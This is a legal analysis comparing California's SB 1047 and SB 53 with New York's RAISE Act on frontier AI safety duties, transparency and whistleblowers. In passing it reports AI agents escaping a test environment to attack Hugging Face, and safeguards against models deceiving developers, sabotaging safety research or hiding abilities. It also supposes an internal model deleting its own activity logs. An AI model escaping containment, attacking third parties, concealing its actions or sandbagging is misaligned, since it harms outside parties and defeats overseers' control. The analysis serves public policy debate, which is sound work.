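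The words "substantially similar form" matter when a model combines scattered facts. According to the committee's 2025 analysis, a search engine might lead someone to information about deadly pathogens, while a frontier model can combine that information and guide the user through making a new pathogen. That guidance is not public, even if the separate facts are. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't protect a model that carries out an attack using well-known techniques.

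SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE as amended all exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. For example, if a gang uses a model to translate the menus of a hacking tool it already has, the model's developer is not responsible for harm done with the tool. The exclusion adds little to SB 53 and RAISE, because their definition already requires a material contribution.

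These newer laws also exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If the US military lawfully used a frontier model to destroy $2 billion of an enemy's computer systems, that would not count. The exclusion doesn't cover unlawful federal acts, state agencies or foreign governments.

SB 53 doesn't count falls in share prices as property damage, and neither does the matching section of New York's code, the New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026). Without this rule, the damage from a modest cyberattack could pass $1 billion just because investors sold the victim's shares. Other intangible property does count, which could include stolen trade secrets. SB 1047 and RAISE as passed don't exclude share losses, so an attorney general could have tried to count them.

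RAISE as passed has none of these exclusions, but its causal tests can exclude some of the same cases. If a terrorist could have found the model's instructions in a library, a court may doubt that the model "materially enabled" the attack.

### A power grid attack and a hundred frauds

Suppose a cyberattack does $700 million of damage to California's power grid and kills nobody. Under SB 1047, this is a critical harm whether the model attacked the grid itself or gave human hackers precise instructions. It is neither a critical harm under RAISE as passed nor a catastrophic risk under the newer laws, because the damage is below $1 billion.

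If the blackout also costs businesses $400 million in sales, the total rises to $1.1 billion, which could change the result. RAISE as passed counts "damages to rights in money or property", which might include lost sales. If so, it would cover an attack by the model itself. SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property, which includes spoiled food but probably not lost sales.

All four texts cover an attack that does $1.5 billion of damage to the grid if the model carries it out alone. But if human hackers carry it out on the model's instructions, SB 53 and RAISE as amended don't cover it, however great the damage, because they cover only cyberattacks that the model itself conducts. This is a large gap. SB 53's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers of "malicious uses", and the act calls for a liberal reading, but a court would struggle to ignore the definition's requirement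 of "no meaningful human oversight".

Suppose a model, acting alone, commits a hundred separate frauds of $12 million each, for a total of $1.2 billion. Neither SB 1047 nor RAISE as passed requires the harm to come from a single incident, so the losses are added together and the frauds count as critical harm. The newer definition covers theft by fraud, but these frauds don't count under it because a single incident must reach the threshold, and each one is far too small.

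A lawyer could argue that the hundred frauds are one incident, and the argument is strong if one instruction started them all overnight. It is weak if the frauds were spread over a year and served unrelated criminals. The drafting history also counts against it, because the June 2024 version of SB 1047 covered infrastructure attacks "in a single incident or over multiple related incidents" and California's drafters didn't use that wording in SB 53. New York's courts might read the law more strictly than California's, because S8828 has no clause calling for a liberal reading.

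The table also includes an attack with a chemical weapon that kills 60 people, which the newer laws cover but RAISE as passed does not. The table assumes that the developer could have foreseen each event and that no exclusion applies.

| Event | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 and RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model attacks grid, $700 million** | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
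| **Hackers attack grid on model's instructions, $700 million** | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| **Model attacks grid, $1.5 billion** | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| **Hackers attack grid on model's instructions, $1.5 billion** | Covered | Probably not | Not covered |
| **Model commits 100 frauds, $1.2 billion in total** | Covered | Covered | Probably not |
| **Chemical weapon made with model's expert help kills 60** | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered |

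### What follows for developers' duties

SB 1047 and RAISE as passed prohibit releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if nobody has been hurt yet, so the definition of critical harm determines which releases are illegal. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model it knew would help hackers cause blackouts costing $700 million, but RAISE as passed would not have.

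In SB 53 and RAISE as amended, the definition of catastrophic risk determines what large developers must cover in their frameworks, the risk summaries in their transparency reports and their reports on internal use. A large developer could comply with a framework that covers hacking by unsupervised models but omits the help its model gives to human hackers.

A company may choose to cover human-led hacking in its framework anyway, but that promise may not be binding. Both laws define a frontier AI framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so the company could argue that a promise about other risks isn't part of the framework it must follow. The ban on false statements is similarly limited to statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, so a lie about how often a model helps with small frauds would probably not violate it.

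SB 53 defines catastrophic risk slightly more broadly in its protections for employees who report dangers, where the term covers any foundation model, not just those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A safety employee at a frontier developer can report a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company's framework doesn't have to mention that model. RAISE as amended has no whistleblower provisions.

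## A duty to prevent harm or a duty to publish and follow a plan

SB 1047 would have regulated a developer before it trained a covered model, before it used or released the model, and every year after that. RAISE as passed starts at deployment. SB 53 and RAISE as amended rely on a plan that each developer writes itself.

### Before training under SB 1047

California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers, before training a model, to build the ability to shut it down, put a written safety and security protocol into effect, and protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers such as foreign intelligence services.

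The bill required the protocol's protections to be good enough that a developer who carried them out would meet its duty to take reasonable care. The testing procedure had to cover the model and its derivatives, and it had to address the possibility that someone would use the model to create another dangerous one. The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. For example, a promise that three outside virologists will spend 200 hours trying to get weapons advice from the model would be specific enough, unlike a promise to "test thoroughly".

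The developer then had to carry out the protocol as written, review it every year and put senior staff in charge of compliance. A catch-all clause also required the developer to use reasonable care to take "other appropriate measures" against unreasonable risks, so it could not defend itself just by showing that it had followed its own protocol.

The developer writes the protocol before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The annual review and a separate assessment before release partly make up for this weakness.

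### Before use or release under SB 1047

After training, the developer had to assess whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. The developer also had to take reasonable care to add safeguards and to make the model's actions traceable to it.

Section 22603(c) then banned release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The ban also applied to the developer's own use, except for training, "reasonable evaluation" and legal compliance. A company could not have used such a model to work on its own products while it prepared a safer version for the public.

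A dangerous capability alone would not have triggered the ban, because safeguards affect the risk. Suppose a model can explain how to make a nerve agent. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, filters out requests for instructions and checks who its customers are, the remaining risk may be reasonable. If it publishes the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards, so the release might be illegal.

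The words "reasonable evaluation" could have mattered in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general could have argued that testing models with strong hacking skills in an insecure environment is not reasonable evaluation, so the ban applied. He would still have had to show that the tests carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a much larger harm than the break-in.

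### How a court would judge reasonable care

The bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

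These were "relevant but not conclusive", so a court could also have weighed other factors. The developer also had to consider industry best practices and guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.

American courts have long experience with reasonable care in other fields. A well-known test, which the judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, compares the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Skipping the precaution is careless if

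B < P × L,

where P is the probability that the precaution would remove. Say a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of enabling an attack that does $20 billion of damage, and an extra month of testing, at a cost of $3 million, would halve that chance. The testing prevents an expected loss of $10 million, so a careful developer would do it. But if the initial chance is 1 in 100,000, the testing prevents an expected loss of only $100,000 and isn't worth its cost. Experts can easily disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe by a factor of 100, and then the formula gives no clear answer.

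SB 1047's release ban doesn't contain the words "reasonable care". It depends on whether an unreasonable risk exists, while the four considerations help decide whether the developer was careful. A developer might take reasonable care, including running excellent tests, and still miss a dangerous ability that nobody expected. It may then release a model that no one would have approved with full knowledge. The bill doesn't make clear whether a court should judge the risk by what the developer could have known.

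### The release ban in RAISE as passed

The New York State Senate's S6953-B imposes no safety duties before training. Before deploying a model, a large developer must put a safety protocol into effect, keep test records and "implement appropriate safeguards" against unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill separately forbids deploying a model if that would create such a risk. "Deploy" includes the developer's own use but excludes evaluation of any kind, so the ban would not have covered OpenAI's tests.

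The protocol must describe "reasonable protections and procedures" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. RAISE as passed therefore also sets a minimum standard, but it is looser than SB 1047's and doesn't list factors for a court to consider.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "strict liability", which usually means liability no matter how careful the defendant was. The label is only partly accurate. The state doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless or knew of the danger, but a developer isn't automatically liable when its model enables a disaster, because the state must prove that the risk was unreasonable. That is hard to judge without considering which precautions were available and what they would have cost.

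The March 2026 amendment removed the release ban, the duty to implement safeguards and the requirement that the plan's protections be reasonable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendment also dropped the "substantial factor" and "probable consequence" tests for harm that other people inflict. Dropping these tests favours the state, but it can't help the state enforce the release ban, which the same amendment removed.

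### The ten subjects of a frontier AI framework

Under the California Legislature's 2025 act, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects:

- building national and international standards and industry best practices into the framework
- setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing models against them
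- applying mitigations based on the results
- reviewing those results and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new transparency report
- securing unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- internal governance to make sure that staff carry all this out
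- managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that circumvents oversight

The list is sensible and explicitly covers internal use, but the act sets no minimum level of safety for any item. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using third parties, but that approach could be to use them rarely. The only limit is the definition of a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. A document that mitigated nothing would arguably not be a framework, but one that mitigated very little would qualify.

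New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), covers the same ten subjects. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" them, while New York requires one that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them. "Handles" suggests actual practice, whereas a company can describe an approach in general terms. For example, a framework might state that the company "evaluates biological risks using a range of methods and decides on mitigations case by case". This might be enough in California, but New York could challenge it because it isn't detailed.

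The extra words make the developer's promises more specific and therefore easier to enforce, but they don't raise the minimum level of safety, because a developer can describe a weak procedure in great detail.

### How a developer's promises become binding

Several large developers published safety frameworks before any law required them. At that time, a company that broke its own framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had deceived its customers. SB 53 adds a civil penalty for a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework".

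Both enacted laws still let a developer modify its framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but neither law clearly requires it to publish before acting on the change. A company could arguably shorten its tests, release a model the next day and publish the new framework three weeks later. The attorney general's best answer is that the law requires a developer to comply with its published framework, which remains the old version until the new one is published.

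Having to justify the change publicly may deter some companies from weakening their safety plans. But neither law requires a good justification, so a company might comply by saying that its competitors test less.

### False statements

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements by any frontier developer about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. It also forbids large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The amended RAISE Act copies both rules. Both rules cover statements a chief executive makes in an interview as well as those in official documents.

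Both laws exempt a statement that was both made in good faith and "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who sincerely tells reporters that the company has finished its safety tests, without having asked anyone, has acted in good faith but probably not reasonably.

RAISE as passed is narrower. It covers only statements and omissions in or about the documents that the act requires, and only if the developer made them "knowingly". The amendment removed the need to prove knowledge, one of the few changes that made the act stricter. SB 1047 bans false or misleading statements about a developer's protocol only if they also violate another state law.

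### A weak plan followed and a strong plan broken

Two invented companies illustrate how far the designs differ. The first, a lax lab, has a framework that covers all ten subjects in detail but treats a model as dangerous only if it could build a biological weapon with no human help. Its staff give a model a short questionnaire, find it below that threshold and release it without special safeguards. Other labs have outside biologists test comparable models, and such tests would have revealed that this one can coach a graduate student through making a deadly virus.

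The careful lab promises four weeks of testing by outside biologists before every release. When a rival launches a new model, the lab releases its own after one week of testing. Its safeguards are the best in the industry, and the other three weeks would have found no problems.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE as passed | SB 53 and RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lax lab** | Violation | Probable violation | Probably no violation |
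| **Careful lab** | Violation, but no civil penalty | Probable violation | Violation |

Under SB 1047, the lax lab gets credit for following its protocol, but the other three considerations count against it. Its protocol doesn't meet the standard of reasonable care, and the release probably also violates the ban. The result is similar under RAISE as passed, unless a court accepts that a terrorist's misuse of the model is not a "probable consequence" of releasing it.

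The lax lab probably complies with SB 53 and RAISE as amended, because it wrote and published a framework and followed it. The attorney general could argue that the lab's threshold is too high to identify models that "could pose a catastrophic risk", but both laws refer to the thresholds the developer itself uses.

The careful lab violates SB 53 and RAISE as amended by not following its own framework. If it also announces that it completed the promised tests, that is a second violation. SB 1047 would have required the lab to carry out its protocol as written, so the lab would have violated that bill too, but civil penalties would have required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. RAISE as passed requires a developer to "implement" its protocol, and a court would probably hold that a lab that promised four weeks of testing and did only one had not done so.

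The two enacted laws can therefore penalise the safer lab but not the more dangerous one. This has some justification, because the public relied on the safer lab's promise and frameworks would be worthless if the law ignored broken promises. But after a penalty, the safer lab's lawyers will probably advise it to reduce its commitment to one week.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken its framework came about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Chief executive Sam Altman described it as the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's system for classifying risks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). For models in that category, the framework requires safeguards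 against a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true abilities.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In its safety report for the model, OpenAI explained that the safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed, based on indirect tests and expert judgment, that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

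The Midas Project responded that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. (The California State Assembly's committee analysis lists Encode, under its earlier name, among SB 53's sponsors.)

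The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public enforcement action or court ruling on the allegation seems to have followed, so it remains unsettled whether OpenAI broke the law.

SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the same approach would suit a framework, which the developer drafts alone. But courts are also reluctant to penalise someone for breaking an unclear rule. The instruction in SB 53 to interpret the act liberally doesn't clearly extend to a company's framework.

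If OpenAI's explanation in the safety report only clarified what the framework already meant, OpenAI complied. But if the explanation added a condition, it looks like a material modification, which OpenAI would have had to publish in a new version of the framework with a justification. Even if a court rejected OpenAI's interpretation, the good-faith exception would protect its public claim that it was complying, as long as the interpretation was honest and reasonable.

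SB 1047 would have made this dispute less likely because it required protocols that outsiders could easily check. New York's "in detail" requirement is the closest surviving rule, but it doesn't apply until January 2027.

### Arguments over the duty of care

The usual objection to imposing a duty of care on frontier AI developers is that nobody knows what it would require. Engineers have built bridges for centuries, so a court can ask experts what a careful engineer would do. Frontier AI has no comparable body of practice, and developers disagree even about how to measure the dangers. A company could spend heavily on safety and still not know whether releasing its model was legal.

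SB 1047's comparison with other developers is a partial answer, because a court can see that one lab did far less testing than its peers without knowing the ideal level. The comparison would work less well if all the labs were careless, since a weak protocol would then look normal, although the bill let a court look beyond industry practice. SB 53 also leaves uncertainties, as the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute shows, but a developer can remove most of them by writing its plan more clearly. It can't settle what "reasonable" means in the same way.

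SB 53's main weakness, as the two labs show, is that it rewards modest promises. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the bill sets a low floor, under which a company adopts a voluntary plan of its choice, is honest about it and changes it as needed.

Supporters can reply that publication itself puts pressure on companies, because customers, employees and journalists can compare frameworks, and a company that weakens its plan must explain why. This pressure is real, but it works best on companies that care about their reputation for safety, which probably need it least. A legislature could reduce the problem without adopting a full duty of care by borrowing SB 1047's rule that outsiders must be able to check whether a company has followed its plan. A company could still promise little under that rule, but outsiders would be able to see that it had.

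Another defence of SB 53 is that lawmakers don't yet have enough evidence to write good rules. The act's findings include the goal of building a "robust and transparent evidence environment", and they cite the recommendations of an expert working group on frontier models. Published frameworks and incident reports could show which precautions work, and a later law could then require them. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) instead says that lobbying by the tech industry weakened the bill.

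Waiting for evidence is risky because the evidence may come from a disaster. SB 53 also has no mechanism for turning evidence into safety standards, so the legislature would have to pass another bill to set them. The Hugging Face attack has already changed some minds. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack and that Wiener called this a mistake. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it called for California's law to go further, according to Fortune (2026). One expert told the magazine that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors.

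Opponents of a duty of care also worry that after a catastrophe, any test a company skipped will look like an obvious mistake, even if skipping it was sensible at the time. SB 1047 was somewhat exposed to this objection because its civil penalties applied only after harm or an imminent threat, when hindsight is strongest. Its record-keeping rules would have helped careful developers show a court what they had tested and what they knew before release. The attorney general could also have sought an injunction before any harm occurred, when hindsight could not distort the judgment.

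SB 1047 handles a lax lab better, because a law that lets each company choose its own level of safety has no obvious way to deal with a company that sets it too low. But under SB 1047, courts would have had to judge probabilities that even specialists can't estimate well.

### Ordinary negligence law still applies

Developers can still owe a duty of care under ordinary negligence law, even though these statutes dropped it. Negligence law lets an injured person sue someone whose failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE as passed all state that their duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, and that they don't limit existing rights or remedies.

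SB 53's findings go a little further, declaring that the legislature wants more transparency but that collective safety also depends on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. A finding doesn't create an enforceable duty, but it would help an injured person answer a developer who argued that California expected no more care than publishing a framework and following it.

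The framework could become evidence in a negligence case. If the careful lab's model hurt someone, the victim's lawyers would point out that the lab had considered four weeks of testing necessary. The lax lab could show that it followed its plan, but a jury could decide that the plan was careless.

Negligence law is only a partial substitute for SB 1047's duty, though. A victim generally must have already suffered harm and must prove that the developer's carelessness caused it, which is difficult when a criminal misused the model. The developer may also argue that it owed no duty to a stranger who never used its product. SB 1047 would have let the state enforce reasonable care before anyone was hurt.

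California is now trying to do something similar under older laws. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026), the alleged unfair acts include developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. That comes close to alleging a breach of a duty of care.

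Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the attorney general wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack. If the state wins, the court may create a version of the duty in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, without the bill's list of considerations to guide it.

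## What the public sees and what only the government sees

To judge whether a developer took reasonable care or followed its own plan, a court needs to know what the developer did. Most of that information starts out inside the company. The table groups the main documents that companies share outside by who can read them.

| | Anyone can read | Only the government receives |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | Redacted safety protocol; redacted audit report | Compliance statements; incident reports; full protocol and audit report on request |
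| **SB 53** | Framework; transparency reports | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports |
| **RAISE as amended** | Framework; transparency reports; list of large developers | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports; ownership statements |

RAISE as passed resembled SB 1047. According to a summary on JD Supra, which carries law firms' client alerts, a developer had to publish its protocol and send copies to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The developer could redact these copies to protect public safety, trade secrets, confidential information, or the privacy of employees and customers.

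### Protocols and compliance statements in SB 1047

SB 1047 would have required a developer to publish its redacted protocol before it began training a covered model, so the public would have seen the plan well before the model. The attorney general would have received the same redacted copy and could have asked for the full one.

The yearly compliance statement would have gone only to the attorney general. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign it, and it had to cover:

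- how serious the critical harms from the model might be
- the risk that following the protocol would not be enough to prevent them
- how the signing officer had checked compliance, including which documents they read and which outsiders they relied on

The later laws require no statement like the second item. A company can follow its protocol fully while knowing that the protocol has gaps, and the statement would have required a named executive to address that risk in writing.

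The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's release, or of its first internal use for anything except training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance, so the attorney general would have learned about some models that the public had never heard of. But the developer had to repeat the statement each year only while the model was in "commercial or public use". A model used only inside the company would have needed just one statement, however long the company used it, unless a court counted that use as commercial.

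### Transparency reports

SB 53 and RAISE as amended require a transparency report no later than the moment a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Under the California Legislature's 2025 act, which New York copied on this point, every frontier developer's report must give:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
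- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model
- the results of those assessments
- how far outside evaluators were involved
- other steps it took to follow its framework for this model

Nothing on the first list requires a developer to run a safety test or publish its result. A startup with $20 million in revenue and a model well above 10^26 operations could comply by publishing half a page that ends with a line forbidding illegal use. The California State Assembly's committee analysis describes the smaller developers' report as "high-level" and says the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures.

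The second list is more useful, but it requires only summaries. Suppose two labs run the same virology test on their models. One publishes the scores, the method and the testers' names, while the other writes that its tests "found no significant increase in risk". Both can argue that they summarised their results. California's law encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in these disclosures, but New York omitted this sentence from its law. Both laws accept a system card or model card, the longer document that many labs already publish with a new model, if it contains the required items.

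The transparency report is due only when the developer deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving someone access mainly for development or evaluation doesn't count. A lab can therefore give a model to outside testers and use it throughout the company for a year without publishing a report on it.

### Why internal use matters

Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that laboratories often run more advanced models internally than they sell, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on a research model that OpenAI had never released. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that would normally block high-risk hacking, to measure the agents' full ability. According to KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, Hugging Face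 found and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

A company can also use a model to build its next models, so the model affects later products even if no customer ever uses it. California officials recommended in November 2026 that the state require transparency into automated AI research, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). They also want the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

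SB 53 gives the state limited information about how large frontier developers use their own models internally. Each developer must send OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from this use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells OES in writing. An earlier draft required public disclosure, but late amendments replaced this with confidential summaries (California Assembly committee analysis, 2025).

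New York's version is the same except that DIGIT must agree to any schedule other than the default. In California, a developer that would rather report once a year only has to notify the state, which could object only on the grounds that the schedule is unreasonable.

The clause requires the developer to summarise "any" assessments it makes, but doesn't require it to make them. That duty comes from the framework, which must describe how the developer assesses the risk from internal use. The developer decides how often to do these assessments. If its framework commits it to one a year, it may have only one to summarise, however often summaries are due.

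Even frequent summaries would be a poor way to warn OES of urgent problems. Pho's report for Mission Local dates OpenAI's first detection of irregular activity to May and the escape to between June and July. A lab that assessed its model in April and reported at the end of June would have sent OES a reassuring summary after the irregular activity had begun. OES depends on incident reports for urgent news, and it told legislators that this attack "did not meet the threshold" for one.

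OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) quotes the company's narrow definition of such an incident as conduct that could break through a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised other parts of the request but welcomed this part, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

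### New York's ownership statement

RAISE as amended bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's S8828, the statement must list the company's names and addresses, its owners, and three contacts for official questions. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or other reported facts change.

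A privately held company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years, while a publicly traded company has to list only owners of 50% or more. When a private lab goes public, its New York list could shrink from a dozen investors to none. Little information is lost, because federal securities rules already require large shareholders of listed companies to disclose their stakes.

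DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed. S8828 bars DIGIT from including the contact details, which suggests that it may publish the rest of the statement, including the owners, but it doesn't have to. The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the state's announcement didn't name any covered companies.

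The RAISE Act's list of companies contains no safety information, but it will help outsiders, who often can't tell which companies must publish a framework. If a company they expected to see is missing, they will at least know to ask why. California has no such list.

### Redactions

SB 1047 allowed a redaction only if it was "reasonably necessary" to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that another law makes confidential. SB 53 and RAISE as amended use the word "necessary" alone, and also permit redactions to protect the developer's cybersecurity or US national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the unredacted version for five years.

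Although "necessary" looks like the stricter test, SB 1047 had a better check on redactions because the attorney general could ask for the unredacted document. The newer laws have no such clause, so an attorney general would have to use general investigative powers or sue, and is unlikely to do either without some reason for suspicion.

Transparency reports may contain few redactions, because a developer that only has to publish a summary can leave out a sensitive result and have no redaction to explain. The ban on misleading statements limits this. A summary that mentions nine reassuring tests but omits an alarming tenth is probably misleading.

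### Public-records exemptions and a wrong section number

Documents that a company sends to the state can still become public. California's Public Records Act and New York's Freedom of Information Law let anyone request government records, and the agency must hand them over unless an exemption applies.

SB 1047 expressly exempted the protocol and the audit report from California's public records act. It had no such exemption for compliance statements or incident reports, so a journalist could have requested them, and the attorney general would have needed one of the act's general exemptions to refuse. SB 53 expressly exempts incident reports, internal-use reports and reports from protected employees.

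New York's drafters seem to have wanted the same result and cited the wrong section. Section 1422(6) exempts a report of internal-use assessments "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but section 1421 doesn't require a developer to send the state anything. The duty to send summaries of those assessments is in section 1422(2). The error probably came from copying SB 53, which puts the framework rules and the duty to send summaries in a single section and cites that section correctly in its exemption. New York's drafters moved the duty to the section on reporting but left the exemption citing the section on frameworks.

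Read literally, the exemption protects no internal-use summary, because it covers reports made "pursuant to section 1421" and developers send the summaries under section 1422. DIGIT's best answer to a records request is that the phrase could describe the assessments instead of the report. Section 1421 requires a framework that covers assessing internal-use risk, so developers make the assessments under that section. A court would probably accept this reading, because otherwise that part of the exemption would have no effect, and because S8828 tells DIGIT to let developers submit the summaries "confidentially".

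The argument isn't certain to succeed, because New York courts read exemptions narrowly and make the agency prove that they apply. If DIGIT lost, general exemptions would still protect trade secrets and details that could endanger people, though perhaps not the whole document. S8828 separately exempts any report that DIGIT passes to another government body, so the literal reading oddly leaves a summary in DIGIT's own files open to requests but exempts the copy it forwards to the attorney general. The legislature could fix both problems by changing one section number.

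### Sharing reports between agencies and states

In California, OES and the attorney general may pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". This permission does not cover internal-use summaries, which OES must restrict to personnel with "a specific need to know". A state lawyer investigating a developer might have such a need, but SB 53 creates no way for that lawyer to get the summary. OES receives the summaries and would notice if a developer failed to send a proper one, but only the attorney general can sue over the failure.

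DIGIT has more freedom to share what it receives. It may send both kinds of document to "other governmental entities", and it must consider sending them to the attorney general.

Those entities don't have to be New York's. Narayan proposes that New York share the reports with other states through an existing platform for financial regulation, which would suit DIGIT because DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services. States without a frontier AI law would then learn about risks that no developer has to report to them. California could also compare what a company told each state and ask about discrepancies, such as a risk called serious in one summary and minor in the other.

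Even if New York shares a report through a secure channel, it can exempt the report only from its own records law, not from another state's. If DIGIT sent a summary to Texas, a resident there could request it under Texas law, and whether Texas had to release it would depend on that state's exemptions. DIGIT may weigh such risks before sharing, so it would probably share first with states that can keep the report confidential. California could receive reports this way but might not be able to send its own to New York, since "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means California agencies.

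### Whistleblowers

Employees can tell the state what a company leaves out of its documents, if the law protects them from being fired for it. SB 1047 would have protected all of a covered developer's employees and corporate officers, as well as the contractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess critical harm. They could have reported a violation to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. They could also have reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm from any AI model, even if the company had broken no law. Either official could have published the complaint, with redactions, if that served the public interest.

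SB 53 protects only a "covered employee", meaning an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Covered employees may report a violation of the act, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate. OES is not on this list, so a safety researcher who uses its public reporting form instead of the attorney general's hotline may lose this protection.

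Other employees are still covered by California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of violations. Suppose a network engineer discovers that an internal model has been deleting its own activity logs. If the company promised in its framework to preserve those logs, it has broken SB 53, and the engineer can safely report it. If the framework doesn't mention logs, the engineer has found a danger that may not be a violation, and neither law clearly protects a report of it. This gap is wide because SB 53 lets each developer decide most of what counts as a violation. California's 2025 expert report had favoured protecting good-faith warnings that go beyond strict legal violations, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations in CA's Working Group Report*.

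An earlier draft of SB 53 extended its whistleblower protections to contractors, but late amendments removed them. Winshell (2025) criticises this change, among others, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Much of what the public knows about the July attack comes from outside investigators whom OpenAI admitted on conditions. SB 53 does not protect people in that position, though SB 1047 probably would have if they had taken a concern to the attorney general.

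SB 53 gives fairly strong protection to the people it covers. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues and can award attorney's fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the act with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights, but finds the protections inadequate overall.

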